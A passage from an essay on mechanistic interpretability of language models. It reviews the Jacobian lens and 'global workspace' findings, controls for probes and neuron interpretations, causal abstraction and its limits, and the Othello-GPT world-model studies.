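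If the model uses a table, changing one entry should affect one pair of digits. If it uses a rotation, turning the dial by one step should shift the last digit of every sum. Feucht and colleagues changed positions on such dials in Llama-3.1-8B and got the expected answers, though only with a signal ten times the normal strength. Swapping one table entry for another worked in Haiku. Because these are different models, the results can't show which description is better for either.

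### A lens for unspoken results

Each attribution graph covers one prompt and takes a lot of work to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the logit lens, it turns a vector from a middle layer into a ranked list of tokens. But it first multiplies the vector by a matrix that stands in for all the remaining layers:

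J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

The fraction is the rate at which the final vector at position t′ changes with the vector at position t in layer l. The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t, and every t′ at or after t. Hernandez and colleagues had also averaged such rates, but over eight subjects of one relation. Averaging over general text shows what a vector tends to make the model output at some point, in any context, and not just what it contributes to the next token of one prompt.

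Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. Up to about layer 38, the lens gives mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it often gives words related to the task that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it gave "spider" in the middle layers. In the last layers, it gives the next token.

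They then tested whether the model uses these words. The lens assigns every token a direction at each layer, so they could measure how much "spider" and "ant" a vector contains and swap the two amounts. For example, amounts of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the vector would stay the same. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

In fifty two-step questions like this, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked best in earlier layers than swapping the answer, with a gap of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model represents the intermediate concept before the answer. It also makes it less likely that the "ant" direction already contains some "6" and that the swap therefore inserts the answer directly.

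A blog post, *J-Space* (2026), repeats the reading part of the spider experiment on Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the ordinary logit lens only after layer 26. The post doesn't report any swaps on Gemma.

### One concept, many operations

If "France" is an input that many parts of a model share, one change to it should affect the answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the answer for China each time. A lookup table with one entry per question would need a separate edit for each entry.

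This is good evidence for part of the mapping analogy, the idea that different functions take the same vector as input. But the swap often failed in the larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words and asked four questions about each kind. It made the expected answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

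Lindsey and colleagues changed the operation while keeping the input the same. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the new features had to be six times as strong as normal. The operation, the word and the language were therefore largely separate, as they would be in a function with three inputs.

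### What works without the shared concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks that don't depend on these directions. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language along these directions. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named French as the language of the passage, Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, and the franc as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore represents the language in more than one form, and it continues the passage using a form that the swap didn't change.

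Line lengths gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.5 can put line breaks in about the right places when it continues a text, which requires some count of the characters. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

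A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except directions for tokens the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to almost zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding an answer in a given passage. On translation, summaries, analogies and writing sonnets, it fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

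Gurnee and colleagues call tasks automatic if they survive and flexible if they don't, but they acknowledge that they can't predict which kind an arbitrary task will be. They count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet scores on TriviaQA, which asks for single facts, also fell below Haiku's. Perhaps the model can recognise a fact among multiple-choice options more easily than it can produce one.

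The lens is also limited to directions for single tokens, so an idea such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words at best. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model relates them. Some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. The noise in the first third of the layers could mean either that these layers contain no such concepts or that the lens can't detect them.

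### Is it a workspace?

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory about the brain, in which many specialised processes run separately and a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the findings with the theory, which they helped to develop. They see a clear match in two functions: many operations can use the same content, and routine processing goes on without it.

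The match is weaker on how information enters the workspace. In the brain, entry is all-or-nothing, and Dehaene and Naccache at first found no evidence of this in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion, but from about layer 38 the vectors shifted to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as support for all-or-nothing entry, but don't consider it fully demonstrated.

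Capacity is also hard to compare. About 25 lens directions are active at once, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, but many of these directions are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through loops, which a transformer lacks while it processes one token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly replace these loops, because each layer can build on the result of the one before.

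### Do more steps need more layers?

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to use successive layers for successive steps. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with the model's depth scaled to 100), and 49 only near the end. Patching experiments confirmed that these results affected the output at those depths and in that order. But Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did not, on average, use deeper layers for harder problems.

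Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Average depth can stay the same while the order of the work changes. For example, the average is 45 whether a simple problem uses layers 40, 45 and 50 for three independent pieces of work or a harder problem uses them for three steps that depend on each other.

Position in the text also matters. Csordás and colleagues weighted each layer by how much skipping it affected later tokens, but the results 21, 42 and 49 appeared one after another at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Their measure would hardly register steps that take place there. This explanation fits the attribution graphs, in which Lindsey and colleagues often found influential features at all depths at the last token, but only in the earlier layers at the tokens before it. Skipping layers in Llama showed a similar pattern.

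A problem with more parts doesn't always need more sequential steps. Haiku finds the last digit and the rough size of a sum in parallel, and its shortcut from Dallas to Austin skips a step.

These explanations reconcile the findings, but they don't show that Llama solves problems the way Opus does. The Claude results come from other models and partly from examples the researchers chose for their clarity, and the test on Llama was small. A fairer comparison would test a single model on problems with two, three and four dependent steps and record the layer at which each intermediate result appears at the last token.

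## How can one tell whether an analogy is true of a model?

Much of the evidence for the three analogies consists of patterns that people can interpret, such as a probe that finds parts of speech or a neuron whose most strongly activating texts share a topic. These patterns can appear even when the model lacks the structure they suggest. Researchers have developed controls to catch such cases, and a stricter test that swaps parts of a computation. But without restrictions, almost any explanation can pass that test.

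### Probes that learn the task

A probe that labels parts of speech correctly may be reading them from the model's vectors, or it may have learned a list of words and their usual labels. A flexible probe can learn such a list even if the vectors show only which word is at each position. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

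| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the random one, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. These results are for ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. Its first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The choice of measure can therefore change which layer seems to handle a task, another reason for caution about the BERT probes.

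*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives "love" the same label every time, though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, so the control rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. Later researchers have designed controls for specific shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

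### Neurons that change their meaning

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a collection of Quora questions, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on a particular date, and in novels they were sentences such as "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

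Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in BERT's vector space, which nobody expects to mean anything. Across four collections of sentences, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

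Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection occupies its own region of the space, with similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. However, they found some directions with a consistent meaning across collections. Their "neurons" are single entries of BERT's final vector, so the figures may not carry over to neurons in the middle of a feed-forward layer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that feed-forward neurons which promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, but accepts that they could still be subject to it.

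### What "LLMs Explain't" tested

*LLMs Explain't* (2026), by Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, tests two interpretability methods, though its title suggests that interpretability has failed in general. One method treats attention maps as diagrams of how words relate. Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token embeddings or added noise and report that the maps still looked linguistically structured, but they give no figures for this.

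The other method predicts properties of words, such as whether something has fur, from BERT's input embeddings. It scored 0.25 on a standard list of 541 concepts, which looks excellent because predicting the list from itself scored only 0.27. Shuffling the properties lowered the score to 0.10. The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals, which these numbers don't support, although 0.10 is close to the maximum of 0.13 for shuffled properties. Replacing only the categories, such as "animal", with random ones lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.23. The paper presents this as a sign that the method ignores meaning, but one would also expect a small drop if most of the properties were still correct.

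These results give good reason to distrust attention maps and prediction scores obtained without controls. They don't concern patching, attribution graphs or any other method that intervenes in the model.

### Swapping parts of a computation

Causal abstraction defines a causal match precisely. A simple algorithm describes a network if making the same swap in matched parts of each changes both in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, presents it as a common language for interpretability research and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

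Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that it first computes s = x + y, represents s in a particular group of neurons, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on 2, 3 and 4, but replace the activations of that group with those from a run on 6, 1 and 5. If the claim is true, this changes s from 5 to 7, so the network should output 7 + 4 = 11. Other accounts of what those neurons represent predict different outputs.

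| What the neurons hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 11 |
| y + z | 8 |
| x alone | 13 |
| the final answer | 12 |
| nothing the network uses | 9 |

The researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. A lookup table with one row for each set of three numbers has no intermediate sum to swap.

Networks rarely store a quantity in its own neurons. For example, one neuron might hold s + z and another s − z. Neither holds s alone, but half their sum equals s. Researchers therefore translate a layer's vector into new numbers, swap some of those, and translate the result back. They usually train the translation so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, and restrict it to linear functions.

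### A translation that does all the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task describes any network that performs it. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that changing the vector at any layer can produce any output. Roughly, each layer's vector then identifies the input, so a powerful enough translation can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and supply a vector that makes the network produce the same output.

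They also tried this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the swaps matched the algorithm perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

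One reply is to allow only linear translations. But this assumes that models store information linearly, which may not always be true and is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear translation sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network itself got the task right, so even a linear translation may learn part of the task.

A better reply is to require correct predictions on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names that weren't in its training data, it mostly failed. Their theorem only shows that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn one from limited data and have it work on new inputs. Probes have the same problem, and a similar solution is to test how well the method works when it can't rely on memorisation.

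### Many circuits, one behaviour

Several explanations can fit even a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

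An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways. Swapping tests of two algorithms found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks allowed more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer.

Each of these circuits is sufficient for XOR. Testing whether each is also necessary should eliminate some of them, but it wouldn't narrow down the algorithms that passed the swapping test. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but say that somebody needs to show why.

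If the aim is to predict or control a model, two analogies that serve this aim equally well seem equally good, as long as their predictions agree. When a lookup table and a rule both fit the tested prompts, researchers can look for a new prompt or intervention for which the two predict different results.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board. Placing a disc flips any line of opposing discs caught between it and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each square where players can move had its own token. The model was never given a board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time.

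A Blockhead-style list of games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. They also trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent.

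The model seemed to store the Othello board non-linearly when probes were trained to predict the colour of each square. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes were then up to 99.6 per cent accurate. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute XOR from those two inputs. A linear method can therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong quantity to look for.

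Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board. To flip a disc, they added the direction for "mine" at that square to the residual stream in every layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' earlier edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games. Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven other language models trained on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, also learned the layout of the board.

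Other researchers describe the same kind of network as a collection of local rules. One rule might be that if an opposing disc at C4 is between my disc at B4 and my new disc at D4, then C4 is now mine. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that some rules may identify legal moves without first working out the board. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often became readable in an earlier layer than the complete board did. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, the model may need only a rough check of each one. Looser criteria for reading the board gave similar results, which matters because predicting the moves doesn't require all 64 squares to be right.

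Both descriptions can be true, because one concerns what information the vectors hold and the other how the model computes and uses it. The model has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move per layer. It has to work out the position from the whole list of moves, and applying many local rules in parallel is one way to do that. One simple rule is that a square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared, and probes could read whether a square was occupied with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first attention heads. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two views, searching for neurons that follow rules while accepting that the model first updates a board and then uses it to predict moves.

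The model seems to use both the board and the local rules. If the rules made the board irrelevant, the descriptions would conflict, and editing the board should have no effect late in the game. But on 1,000 late positions, the edits still left only 0.112 errors on average. Testing rare arrangements of discs, where a set of local rules might have gaps, could tell us more.

### What an intervention can establish

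Philosophers have asked what it would take for the vectors to represent the board, rather than just contain traces of it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to a device that uses the ripples in a pond to work out which block-letter word someone threw in. Although the ripples carry that information, the pond doesn't represent the word.

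On one account, an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, it influences the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model can get the feature wrong. To test the influence on behaviour, researchers have to change the activation and show that the hypothesised influence explains the result better than a general disruption of the model does.

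In their earlier work, Millière and Buckner conclude from the linear edits that the board state causally determines Othello-GPT's outputs. The edits are convincing evidence because they produce a specific set of new legal moves, which random damage would be very unlikely to do. They also bear on the third condition, since the edited model plays as if the board were different. But the researchers created this mistake, so better evidence would be an illegal move in normal play that matched an error in the model's internal board state.

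An intervention is weaker evidence for an analogy when the translation between the analogy's terms and the model's activations is flexible, because the translation itself may produce the new behaviour. This is much less likely when the intervention only adds one fixed direction to the activations. Even then, the result shows that the model uses the information, but the model may have other ways of doing the task.

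Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical. They consider methods that look inside models too fragile to show whether a language model has anything like beliefs, desires or intentions, and want interpretability to be grounded in behaviour. Behaviour may be a reasonable basis for attributing beliefs, since people usually attribute them to each other that way. But it can't settle whether a model works like a lookup table, because Block designed his lookup-table machine to behave exactly like a system that works differently.
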